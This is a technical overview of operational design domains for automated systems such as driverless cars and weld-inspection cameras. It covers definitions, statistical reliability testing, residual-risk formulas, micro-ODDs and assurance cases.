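# Operational design domains and the trustworthiness of AI systems

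## What an operational design domain is and which properties it is meant to support

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. A driverless shuttle's ODD might limit it to six named streets, in daylight, without snow, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The term comes from automated driving, and engineers now also use it for trains, ships, drones, farm machines and factory inspection. Many of them, along with standards bodies and regulators, argue that a well-defined ODD makes an AI system more reliable, easier to assure as safe and more worthy of trust. However, they use several of the words in this argument in different senses.

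### The definition

Most later definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) copy or adapt the one in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from the engineering association SAE International that is usually called J3016. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The first version, from 2014, used the term "driving mode" instead. SAE dropped it because it was imprecise and left out many of the conditions that matter.

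J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the ODD separates the top two. A Level 4 system does all the driving and reaches a safe state on its own when something goes wrong, but only within its ODD. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human can. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 4 more simply as automated driving "under defined conditions" and Level 5 as automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive".

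*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) divides the attributes of an operational design domain into the usual three top-level categories. Scenery covers whatever stays fixed, such as roads and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, atmosphere and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. In one of SAE's examples, which has all three, a feature drives only on fully access-controlled freeways with good lane markings and no construction (scenery), in fair weather (environmental conditions) and in low-speed traffic (dynamic elements).

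All the conditions in an ODD must hold at once. In the simplest case, where each variable *xᵢ* has its own permitted range *Rᵢ*, the vehicle is inside its ODD only if *xᵢ* lies in *Rᵢ* for every *i*. If the ODD requires lane lines, a vehicle on a road without them is outside its ODD even in perfect weather. For this reason, SAE insists that a feature has one ODD with many variables, not several ODDs.

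SAE defines an ODD as the conditions in which a system is "designed to function". This describes an intention and does not include the word "safely", which later definitions often add. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines the ODD as the conditions under which a system "is designed to operate safely". *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024) goes further and treats it as a restriction to the domain where an AI system "acts safely". If an ODD is by definition the region where the system is safe, then every system is safe in its ODD and no test could show otherwise. Only SAE's weaker wording leaves open whether a system is safe in its ODD, so that testing can answer the question.

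SAE notes that manufacturers may also set the boundary of an operational design domain for business reasons, such as revenue potential or their strategy for managing risk. The boundary therefore doesn't measure what the system can do. For example, a taxi company might leave out a suburb whose streets its cars could handle because too few people there would pay for a ride.

The concept of an operational design domain can also apply beyond self-driving cars. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies SAE's definition word for word to vehicles that a person drives remotely, on the grounds that limits that follow from a system's capability are of the same kind in both cases. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies the concept to farming.

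### Neighbouring terms

A system's *target operational domain* is the real conditions of where and how it is deployed. These may go beyond the ODD. For example, a city may have fog that the designers did not allow for. The *current operational domain* is the real conditions at a given moment. Stettinger and colleagues hold that no practical ODD will ever cover everything in the target domain. They attribute much of the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safety measures are in place, to the gap between the ODD and the target domain.

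An *ODD exit* occurs when current conditions no longer satisfy the ODD. The *fallback* is what the system or a person then does to reach a safe state. The term also covers the response to a breakdown.

It can be harder to tell when a system has left its ODD than the definition suggests. SAE describes a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by relying on its map and the car in front until they reappear. When they later fade for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Both stretches fail the stated requirement, but SAE does not necessarily count a change as brief as the first as an exit, and it leaves the automated system to determine when a change calls for fallback. In practice, the boundary therefore allows for brief lapses that the phrase "clearly visible lane lines" does not mention.

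An ODD describes conditions but does not specify what the system should do in them. Engineers specify that with *behaviour competencies*, measurable capabilities that the system must show within its ODD, such as changing lanes. Stettinger and colleagues point out that the same lane change may carry quite different risks on a motorway and on an urban road, even when one ODD includes both. A list of conditions and a list of competencies would therefore be about equally uninformative on their own.

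A system's *intended purpose*, or what it is for, also differs from its ODD. If someone uses a commuter shuttle as an ambulance on its usual street at noon in dry weather, every condition in the ODD still holds, but the use is outside the intended purpose. The EU's AI Act blurs this distinction somewhat because it counts the specific context and conditions of use as part of the intended purpose.

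### The properties

Awadid and colleagues, following a draft international standard, define *trustworthiness* as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Under this definition, a system that never fails is still not trustworthy if nobody can check its record. Trustworthiness differs from trust, which is an attitude that people can hold even towards systems that do not deserve it.

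The European Commission's expert group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 guidelines: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. An ODD is most directly relevant to robustness and safety, and to transparency, because people can use it to learn the system's limits. It is also somewhat relevant to fairness, because Stettinger and colleagues want the ODD of a transport system to cover the variety of people it will encounter, including differences in skin colour and disability. It is much less clear how a list of operating conditions would support privacy.

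*Reliability* is the probability of performing as required, without failure, under given conditions for a given time or number of uses. Reliability targets vary enormously between fields. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by engineers at the train maker Alstom (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), puts the tolerable rate of hazards for the strictest class of railway safety function between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. The lower figure is equivalent to one hazard in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. The paper gives 80 to 99% as the typical target accuracy for AI models. The two measures are not directly comparable, since many errors create no hazard, but a model that is right 99% of the time and processes one image a minute makes a mistake about every hour and forty minutes.

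*Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance when inputs or conditions vary. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues paraphrase the international standard on the subject as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no model could literally do. An ODD replaces "any circumstances" with a list of specified conditions. Machine learning researchers often mean something narrower, a property of the model at a single input. A model *f* is robust at the input *x*, up to a size *c*, if *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every disturbance δ smaller than *c*. A certificate of this property covers only images close to *x*, whereas an ODD covers all images that meet its conditions, and two of those may differ in nearly every pixel.

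A related term is the *out-of-distribution input*, an input unlike a model's training data. A model can perform worse on such inputs without warning, even if it scored well in every test.

*Safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A system can be safe without being reliable, like a car that fails to start every other morning but harms nobody. *Safety assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Engineers often present this evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim such as "safe enough in this ODD" to its support. Because safety depends on the system and its surroundings rather than on what people have good reason to believe, a system can be safe before anyone has enough evidence to say that it is.

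### Four tasks, and a camera over a weld

Driving is a complicated example because so much changes at once. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report a smaller case from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, in which a model checks photographs for welding defects. Experts in the field set the acceptable conditions for taking the photographs, limiting the brightness of the image, its rotation (from −30 to +30 degrees) and the translation of the piece within it (up to 5 millimetres).

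Stating the limits is only one of four tasks that people tend to conflate when they say a system "has an ODD", and it is harder than it looks. Awadid and colleagues ask that an ODD be complete, consistent and readable by humans. The three limits on the weld images are readable, but a photograph taken through an oily lens could satisfy all of them and still hide a crack. Somebody could add limits on blur and then on reflections, but it is not obvious when the list would be complete. *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study on automated driving, identifies the same problem with SAE's definition, which leaves wide room for interpretation about what constitutes an ODD and how to argue that one is complete.

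*Testing within the limits* comes next. The ODD tells testers which situations are relevant and which they can leave out. Suppose the testers at the welding plant choose seven rotations ten degrees apart, five levels of brightness and three positions. That makes 105 combinations, and each needs enough pictures of sound and faulty welds to support a conclusion. The testers also need the *operational profile*, which is how often each condition occurs in real use. If nearly every part reaches the camera almost straight, a good average score is very weak evidence of performance on parts at 29 degrees. Awadid and colleagues therefore want a data set to match the ODD in both the range and the distribution of its key characteristics, and they list standard statistical tests of fit, such as chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, for checking the match.

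All of that can happen before the camera is switched on. Once production starts, a component called a *runtime monitor* has to check whether the system is still within its limits. Brightness is easy to monitor because a program can compute it from the pixels. Rotation is harder because the monitor first has to find the part in the picture, and it may get that wrong in the bad images where the check matters.

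Detecting when a system has left its operational design domain is a different problem from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A part tilted at 31 degrees is outside the stated domain even if the training data contained thousands of parts at that angle, so a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images may accept it. The oily lens is inside the domain as written but unlike anything in the training data, and a monitor that checks only the three written limits will accept it.

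The last task is *acting on the crossing*. At the plant, this could mean taking a second photograph, calling a human inspector or halting the line. In driving, the response depends on the level of automation. SAE expects a person to take over from a Level 3 system, whereas a Level 4 system must handle the situation itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on the hazard lamps and calling for roadside assistance. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider it feasible to detect that incoming data have drifted from the ODD and the training data. They consider what follows harder, because if the model needs retraining, the ODD also needs revising, and that is slow and expensive.

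A plant can do any of these badly while doing the others well. It might have exact limits but no monitor, or one whose alarms the night shift has learned to ignore. In either case, the manager could truthfully tell a customer that the system has a well-defined ODD.

### The claim

The case for ODDs contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that a well-defined operational design domain (ODD) improves the system's behaviour, so that it fails less often or does less harm in real use. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues make roughly this claim, writing that clear boundaries help keep AI systems from operating outside their safe zones, which reduces risk and improves predictability. They base this on the concept of an ODD, not on an experiment.

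The other concerns what people can know about the system. A well-defined ODD lets them find out how reliable and safe it is, and show this to others. Awadid and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the attributes of trustworthiness can be assessed only if the ODD is clearly defined. They add that many AI prototypes have no described ODD, or only a vague one that amounts to whatever the training data covered.

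Writing down three limits changes what a tester can check, but it does not change the weld model, which will make the same mistakes on the same images. Stating the limits and testing against them is therefore enough to begin supporting the claim about knowledge. The claim about behaviour also requires a working monitor and fallback, an operator who keeps the system within the limits, or designers who used the limits to set themselves an easier problem. SAE observes that Level 4 automation is technically less demanding in a simple, highly structured domain than on open roads in bad weather. The task is easier because the domain is narrow, but how narrow a domain is does not determine how precisely it is defined.

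## The reasoning: why a stated boundary makes reliability claims testable

The claim that a well-defined ODD lets people find out how reliable a system is rests more on argument than on experiments. A failure rate is meaningful only relative to a set of conditions, and an ODD specifies those conditions. Testers can then sample them, and the results support a claim about the system's reliability only under those conditions. The logic is sound, but it depends on assumptions that are easy to violate.

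### A failure rate needs conditions

Suppose the model that inspects welds misjudges 1 in 10,000 parts that reach the camera nearly straight, and 1 in 100 parts tilted more than 25 degrees. Its overall failure rate then depends on how many parts are tilted that far. It misjudges about 2 in 10,000 parts if 1% are, and about 21 in 10,000 if 20% are. The model is the same in both cases, and every part is within the ODD's limit of 30 degrees.

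Software engineers handle this with the operational profile. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs in use, and *F*(*x*) is 1 when the system fails on *x* and 0 when it does not, then

probability of failure = Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every input. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this to chatbots and reports that the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resembled the easier set nine times in ten would get about 87% right answers, and someone with an even mix about 73%.

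The same sum shows why a count of known bugs is a poor measure of reliability. In a study of large IBM software products, many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

An ODD specifies which inputs count toward a reliability estimate. Without one, a tester and a manufacturer could disagree about whether a misread photograph taken in near darkness is a failure or a misuse, with no written basis for settling it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that engineers need to know the distribution of a learned component's inputs before they can set its performance targets, and that this requires a validated ODD from which to draw data. The rest of the system must also keep inputs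 outside the ODD from reaching the component.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the testers at the plant draw 3,000 parts at random from normal production and the model judges all of them correctly. If the model fails on each part independently with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for *p* = 0.001. So either the model fails less than about once in 1,000 parts, or the testers got a result that had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. Statisticians call 0.001 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

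To show that a failure rate is below *p*, testers need about −ln(*α*)/*p* trials without a failure, where *α* is the risk of error they accept. For *α* = 0.05, that is about 3/*p* trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) presents the same expression as the stopping rule in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even though no component is broken. The rule determines how far a test fleet must drive without a hazardous event.

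*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence in the bound means that a system with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have completed the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To calculate that probability, an assessor must use the Bayesian approach, which requires first stating how probable the different failure rates were before the test.

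At one photograph a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. For the strictest railway functions, with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁹ hazards per hour, testers would need 3 billion hours without a hazard, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, find the same problem with airliners, where even 1,000 copies of a system running in parallel would need more than a century. They argue that testing becomes feasible when assessors already have strong reasons to believe that the software contains no faults. If assessors are 95% confident of this, *n* failure-free hours justify expecting about 10*n* more. But they warn that this confidence may not be possible for AI components, because nobody understands well enough how they work. An ODD therefore lets everyone agree on which test would settle the question without shortening the test.

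The trials must also be independent, and real ones often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 parts came from 30 shifts of 100. The lamp and the lens stay the same within a shift, so in the worst case all 100 trials succeed or fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) deals with less extreme cases by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a system that has just failed will fail again.

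A log can also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They restrict each claim to one "operational slice", such as urban junctions with traffic lights in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in the slice, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would know only that the monitor had missed between zero and four dangers. They show that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also concede that a car's successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

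A claim that allows for all this is fairly long. Zhao's example, for a customer-support chatbot, specifies the population of customers, the version of the service, the unit of use (one conversation about a disputed bill) and the severity of failure that counts. It also requires the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below 2.5%. By the reasoning above, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet that threshold. If the software, the customers or the grading method later changes, somebody has to check whether the claim still holds.

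### A million combinations

Testing every combination of conditions in an ODD is impractical for a public road. Even ten attributes with four values each, which is modest for such a road, give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each one once, at one a minute, would take two years, and a single run is very weak evidence about the failure rate in that combination. To show separately for every combination that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need more than 3 billion runs without a failure.

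A common compromise is *pairwise coverage*, a set of tests in which every value of each attribute occurs at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. If a car always fails when the sun is low and the road is wet, whatever the other eight attributes are, at least one test in the set will trigger the failure.

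Pairwise tests can miss a failure that requires three conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and faded lane lines. Each test covers 120 of the 7,680 combinations of three values, so 30 tests cover fewer than half. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) warns that some combinations can be dangerous even when engineers have dealt with every factor individually.

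Coverage does not give a failure rate either. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the residual risk is still unknown after 100% coverage, because coverage measures which parts of the domain the tests have reached, not how often those parts come up in real use. The cut-off points used to divide a continuous quantity like speed into four values are also arbitrary.

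Random sampling avoids the problem of combinations because the upper bound depends on the number of trials, not the number of combinations. A run of 3,000 clean trials supports the same bound for an ODD with a hundred combinations as for one with a million. But the bound applies to an average. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of never appearing in those 3,000 trials, and the system could fail on it every time. Testers therefore need deliberately chosen tests to find faults and random sampling to estimate how often those faults matter. Zhao compares the first to driving lessons, in which the instructor picks the hard manoeuvres, and the second to the driving test.

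### Conditions without frequencies

One objection is that an ODD, as SAE defines it, lists conditions but does not have to include how often they occur. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an operational profile without the distribution. If so, an ODD alone is not enough to define a failure rate or draw a representative sample.

One reply is to add the frequencies of conditions to the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik say an ODD should describe expected distributions and which conditions are rare but still in scope, such as toll booths. The guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* repeats this item.

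*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much it can matter how often each input occurs in use. In a simple example with two-dimensional inputs, the team divided the input space into 62,500 cells. They estimated the failure rate *λᵢ* in each cell and the share of use *Opᵢ* that falls there, then summed the products, Σ *Opᵢλᵢ*. The resulting failure rate was 0.0049, over 60% higher than the 0.0030 they got by weighting every cell equally, because the model made most of its mistakes in a region where inputs were common. The method assumes that the data set reflects real use. The team acknowledges that this may not hold, because developers normally collect training data with a similar number of examples in each category.

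A short usage log makes the frequencies uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on teams of language models, therefore uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each class's share of uses instead of a single figure. If *m* of *M* logged uses fall in a class, its share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior opinion. With *s* = 2 and a log of 50 trips, none of them in fog, the share of foggy trips could be between 0 and about 4%.

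*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the ODD from recorded data, using a measure closely related to an estimate of how densely the recordings cover each region of conditions. This method could provide both the ODD's boundary and rough frequencies for the conditions inside it. However, if engineers collected the recordings for variety, with as many snowy drives as dry ones, the frequencies would be wrong for most cities.

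Testers can also make a reliability claim without knowing how often each part of the ODD occurs. If they show that the failure rate is below some limit in every part, then it is below that limit for any mix of the parts. This is practical for an ODD with five parts, but one with a million would again require the 3 billion tests.

### Conditions nobody listed

Koopman and Fratrik drew up their list from experience with various autonomous vehicle projects. The section on ODDs alone includes road camber, air density, glare, electromagnetic interference, social norms, the age of the map and blue stop signs. They call the whole list "almost certainly incomplete". *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), a web page that reprints this section, adds the example of Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, which is so steep that cars slide down it in winter. It is less than four miles from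 downtown, so an ODD drawn as a circle around the city centre could easily include it by accident. Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying what a system assumes about its environment is often among the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering it.

This is a serious problem for tests built from the list. If testers stage a photograph for every combination of brightness, rotation and position, none will show the effects of an oily lens. It is less of a problem for trials drawn at random from production. Oily lenses will turn up there as often as they do in use, whether or not anyone listed them, so the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 accounts for them.

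Random sampling includes unlisted conditions only at the frequency they had during the test. If the plant later switches to a machine that sprays more oil, the failure rate may rise while all three written conditions still hold. People can watch a listed condition for changes, which seems to be the main advantage of listing it, and random sampling does not replace that.

Engineers can search for missing conditions systematically. For a simulated underwater robot, Dong and colleagues begin with properties the operators want, such as keeping a safe distance from a pipeline, and ask how each could be violated and why. Any cause in the water rather than in the robot is a natural candidate for the ODD. But nobody can prove that such a search has found every relevant condition, and Koopman and Fratrik note that "unlikely" events happen frequently to some vehicle in a large fleet.

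### Risk beyond the boundary

So far the argument covers only use inside the ODD. To estimate total risk, note that every use falls into one of three cases: the system is inside its ODD, or it is outside and the monitor detects this, or it is outside and the monitor misses it. Let *u* be the share of use inside the ODD, *d* the share of exits that the monitor catches and *f* the probability that the fallback fails. Let *r*ᵢₙ and *r*ₒᵤₜ be the system's own failure rates inside and outside. Then

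total risk = *u* · *r*ᵢₙ + (1 − *u*) · *d* · *f* + (1 − *u*) · (1 − *d*) · *r*ₒᵤₜ

Suppose 99% of use is inside the ODD, with a failure rate of 0.0001, and 1% is outside, with a failure rate of 0.1. The monitor catches 90% of exits, and the fallback fails 1% of the time. Failures inside the ODD contribute 0.000099 to the overall failure rate, failed fallbacks contribute 0.00009, and exits the monitor misses contribute 0.0001, for a total of 0.000289. About two thirds of the risk comes from the 1% of use outside the ODD. Without the monitor, the total would be about 0.0011, nearly four times as high.

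The table shows how the total responds to other changes, in failures per million uses.

| Case | Inside | Outside, detected | Outside, missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99 | 90 | 100 | 289 |
| No monitor | 99 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| System ten times more reliable inside | 10 | 90 | 100 | 200 |
| Monitor catches 99% of exits | 99 | 99 | 10 | 208 |
| Half as much use outside | 100 | 45 | 50 | 195 |
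| Half of all missed exits end in failure | 99 | 90 | 500 | 689 |

In this example, an operator who halves the time spent outside the ODD reduces the risk slightly more than a developer who makes the system ten times more reliable inside it.

The last row covers the case where the monitor misses exactly the exits that are also hardest for the system. The formula uses 0.1 as the failure rate after a missed exit, but fog thick enough to make the monitor miss the exit may also be thick enough to hide a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to confirm that two such components fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some situations are hard to interpret.

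The formula also omits false alarms, each of which triggers the fallback in a normal situation. If the fallback is as risky in those situations as in any other, false alarms during 1% of use inside the ODD would add about 98 failures per million. If the false alarm rate exceeded roughly 8%, the system would be safer without the monitor. The 90% detection rate is also an assumption, and only experiments can replace it with a measured figure.

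Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A fallback that stops a car awkwardly on the shoulder is a less serious failure than a crash into a wall. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a sum over critical scenarios in which each scenario's likelihood and failure probability are multiplied by a value for the resulting hazard. The three terms here could also be weighted by hazard.

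Tests inside the ODD measure only *r*ᵢₙ. The figure for *r*ₒᵤₜ is probably the least certain in the calculation, because engineers have the least reason to collect data on conditions they did not design for.

### Narrowing the domain

A manufacturer could make almost any system look reliable by shrinking its ODD, for example by restricting a driverless car to one empty car park at noon.

The usual reply is that a stated boundary makes this trick visible. A city considering the car can compare the car's ODD with the target operational domain and see that an ODD limited to one car park is of no use. To help with this comparison, a manufacturer should report both the failure rate and the share of intended use that falls inside the ODD. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) uses *permissiveness* for a related quantity, how free a system is to operate without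 violating its safety constraints.

The trick is harder to spot when the manufacturer redraws the boundary after the test. Suppose five of the 3,000 weld inspections fail, all at rotations above 28 degrees, and the manufacturer lowers the limit from 30 degrees to 28. This may be sensible engineering, but the remaining trials no longer support the usual upper bound on the failure rate, even though they contain no failures, because the manufacturer used the failures to choose the limit. With enough attributes to pick from, a manufacturer can nearly always find a boundary that excludes five failures, even if they happened by chance. It needs fresh trials within the new limits to support the bound.

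A more fundamental objection is that narrowing an ODD moves risk to exits and fallbacks. Suppose the ODD of the system in the table is redrawn to exclude the hardest 9% of use, leaving 90% inside, and the failure rate inside falls from 100 per million uses to 10. Neither the system nor where people use it has changed. The system was failing about once in 1,000 uses in the excluded conditions, but the monitor now hands most of those uses to a fallback that fails once in 100. Total failures rise from 289 per million uses to about 1,018, even though the published failure rate has fallen tenfold.

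Narrowing the ODD does reduce risk if the fallback is safer than the system in the excluded conditions, or if the operator keeps the system from entering them. If the operator cancels the excluded 9% of trips in advance, for example because snow is forecast, the total falls to about 219 failures per million remaining uses. The objection is therefore correct about ODDs that are stated but not enforced, and much weaker against ones that an operator enforces before departure. According to *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, an ODD limits how much a developer's safety case has to cover, but the developer must then ensure that the vehicle will not leave the ODD. The paper proposes four generic strategies for doing this.

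### Micro-ODDs

A wide ODD has the opposite problem, since one rule for all of it must suit the worst conditions it contains. Koopman and colleagues illustrate this with the following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safety formulas from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For two cars that are both travelling at speed *v*, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*²/2*B*

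where *ρ* is the response time of the car behind, *a* its greatest possible acceleration during that time, *b* the weakest braking it can count on, and *B* the strongest braking of the car in front. At 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a car on ice that can count on only 0.05 g of braking must stay 695 metres behind a car that can brake at 1 g. If it can count on 0.6 g, about 41 metres is enough. An ODD that includes both conditions, with a single rule, would require the 695 metres on a dry summer road.

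Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small regions, or *micro-ODDs*, each with strict bounds on things like speed, slope and braking. Within each region, engineers can prove a safe distance for the worst case that the region allows. Outside the whole ODD there are defensive regions, in which the car typically comes to a stop. The car may still select the wrong region. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but think the uncertainty is easier to manage in this form. For example, a car could switch to an icy micro-ODD before a bridge in near-freezing weather without having detected any ice. They add that separate regions are useful only if the car can tell them apart, so separate regions for good and worn brakes don't help a car that never checks its brakes.

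Bloomfield and Rushby use micro-ODDs to organise backup systems. They want simple, conventionally engineered guards that can override an AI driver. A single guard for all conditions would intervene too often and too crudely, so they suggest several, with a detector that recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. In traffic, the guard might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use non-AI camera processing to look further ahead, and control the car's speed.

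The detector then becomes the critical component. Suppose each guard fails once in a million demands in its own micro-ODD and once in 100 in any other, and the detector picks the wrong guard once in 1,000 demands. The system then fails about 11 times per million demands, and 10 of those failures occur because the detector picked the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is "rather simple" and that engineers could conceivably build it without AI, or with AI that has earned some trust. Designers can also make its mistakes less dangerous by having it choose the more cautious micro-ODD when in doubt. In the following-distance example, if the detector reports ice on a dry road, the car leaves an unnecessary 650 metres of empty road, but if it misses ice, the car may be unable to stop in time.

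## Assurance cases and frameworks built on a stated domain

Even if a system rarely fails in tests, deciding whether it is safe enough to use requires an argument that the tests were the right ones and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assurance case makes this argument by dividing a claim about the system into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test log, review or other document to support.

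### Where the domain enters the argument

For the model that inspects welds, the top claim might be that it misjudges fewer than 1 in 1,000 parts when the photographs meet the three limits on brightness, rotation and position. Four smaller claims could support it: the training photographs cover the permitted range, the test photographs are spread across that range as production photographs are, the plant keeps other photographs away from the model, and the three limits leave out nothing important. Engineers often draw such a case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the ODD attached to the top claim as context.

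The ODD limits the top claim and determines what evidence engineers need to collect. If the rotation limit is 30 degrees, for example, somebody has to photograph parts tilted at 29. The case contains no argument about whether the model works on a part tilted at 31 degrees, so a plant that wants to inspect such parts needs a new argument.

The hardest of the four claims to support is that the limits leave out nothing important, as the example of the oily lens showed.

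### Residual risk as a gap between domains

Stettinger and colleagues want to use ODDs and behaviour competencies to assure every AI system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, whether or not it drives. They sort residual risk by when it arises. Boundary risk comes from setting the limits wrongly during design. Deployment risk comes from using the system in conditions that the tested limits do not fully cover. Current risk changes from moment to moment during operation. Each type of risk has one formula for conditions and one for competencies.

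| Residual risk | Conditions | Behaviour competencies |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | (TOD − ODD) / margin | (TBC − BC) / margin |
| Deployment | TOD − ODD | TOD / (TOD ∩ BC) |
| Current, at time *t* | COD(*t*) − ODD | COD(*t*) / (COD(*t*) ∩ BC) |

TOD is the target operational domain and COD(*t*) is the current operational domain. BC stands for the competencies the system has, and TBC for those the target requires. The margin is 1 if engineers drew the boundary by working outward from the conditions they had tested. If they first mapped where the system fails and then drew the boundary some distance away, the margin is that distance.

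Stettinger and colleagues add these terms and require the total to stay below a threshold throughout the system's life. If faults or new restrictions push it above the threshold, the operator can shrink the target domain or the set of competencies. If too little remains to operate safely, the system must come to a safe stop.

The formulas identify real sources of risk, but they do not measure how large the risk is. Suppose two towns buy the same driverless shuttle, whose ODD excludes snow. In the first town, 1% of trips encounter snow, on flat roads, and one in 100,000 of those snowy trips injures somebody. In the second, 20% of trips encounter snow, on a steep hill, and one in 1,000 of those injures somebody. TOD − ODD is snow in both towns, but the expected number of injuries per million trips is 0.1 in the first and 200 in the second.

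Stettinger and colleagues themselves cite the usual definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. A formula that followed it would be

deployment risk = Σ *P*(*x*) · *H*(*x*) · *S*(*x*)

where the sum runs over every condition *x* in the target domain but outside the ODD, *P* is how often the condition occurs, *H* the probability of harm when it does, and *S* the severity of that harm. This separates the two towns. It also needs figures for harm outside the ODD, which are usually the least certain.

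The other formulas have problems too. Current risk is zero whenever conditions are inside the ODD, although systems also fail there. The ratio for competencies is 1 when coverage is perfect and undefined when there is no overlap, and it is unclear what adding this number to a set of weather conditions would mean. The target domain contains conditions while BC contains capabilities, so the two sets have no members in common until somebody lists which conditions each capability can handle.

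Even with a single numerical attribute, the total depends on the units. Suppose the target domain includes speeds up to 100 km/h, the system begins to fail at 80, and the ODD stops at a speed *L* below 80. If each difference is measured as a length, boundary risk is (100 − *L*)/(80 − *L*) and deployment risk is 100 − *L*. Their sum is smallest when *L* is about 75.5 km/h. If an engineer enters the same speeds in metres per second, the sum is smallest at a limit equivalent to 71.5 km/h.

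Stettinger and colleagues at one point call these risks qualitative measures, so the formulas could be read more charitably as a checklist. An assessor would use it to compare the tested domain with the place of use before deployment, and with actual conditions afterwards. These comparisons are worth making, but they cannot support a numerical threshold.

### Six steps to a yes or no

The process that Stettinger and colleagues build around these risks has six steps:

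1. Engineers describe the target application in terms of its ODD and behaviour competencies, and derive restrictions on use from them.
2. They plan which disturbances and faults to inject, to test robustness.
3. They choose scenarios and data sets, labelled with the ODD attributes and competencies that each one covers.
4. They run the system on this material and log the results.
5. They calculate metrics for all seven of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI.
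6. They argue from the results that the tests covered enough of the ODD and the competencies, that they know where the system malfunctions, and that the residual risk is acceptable.

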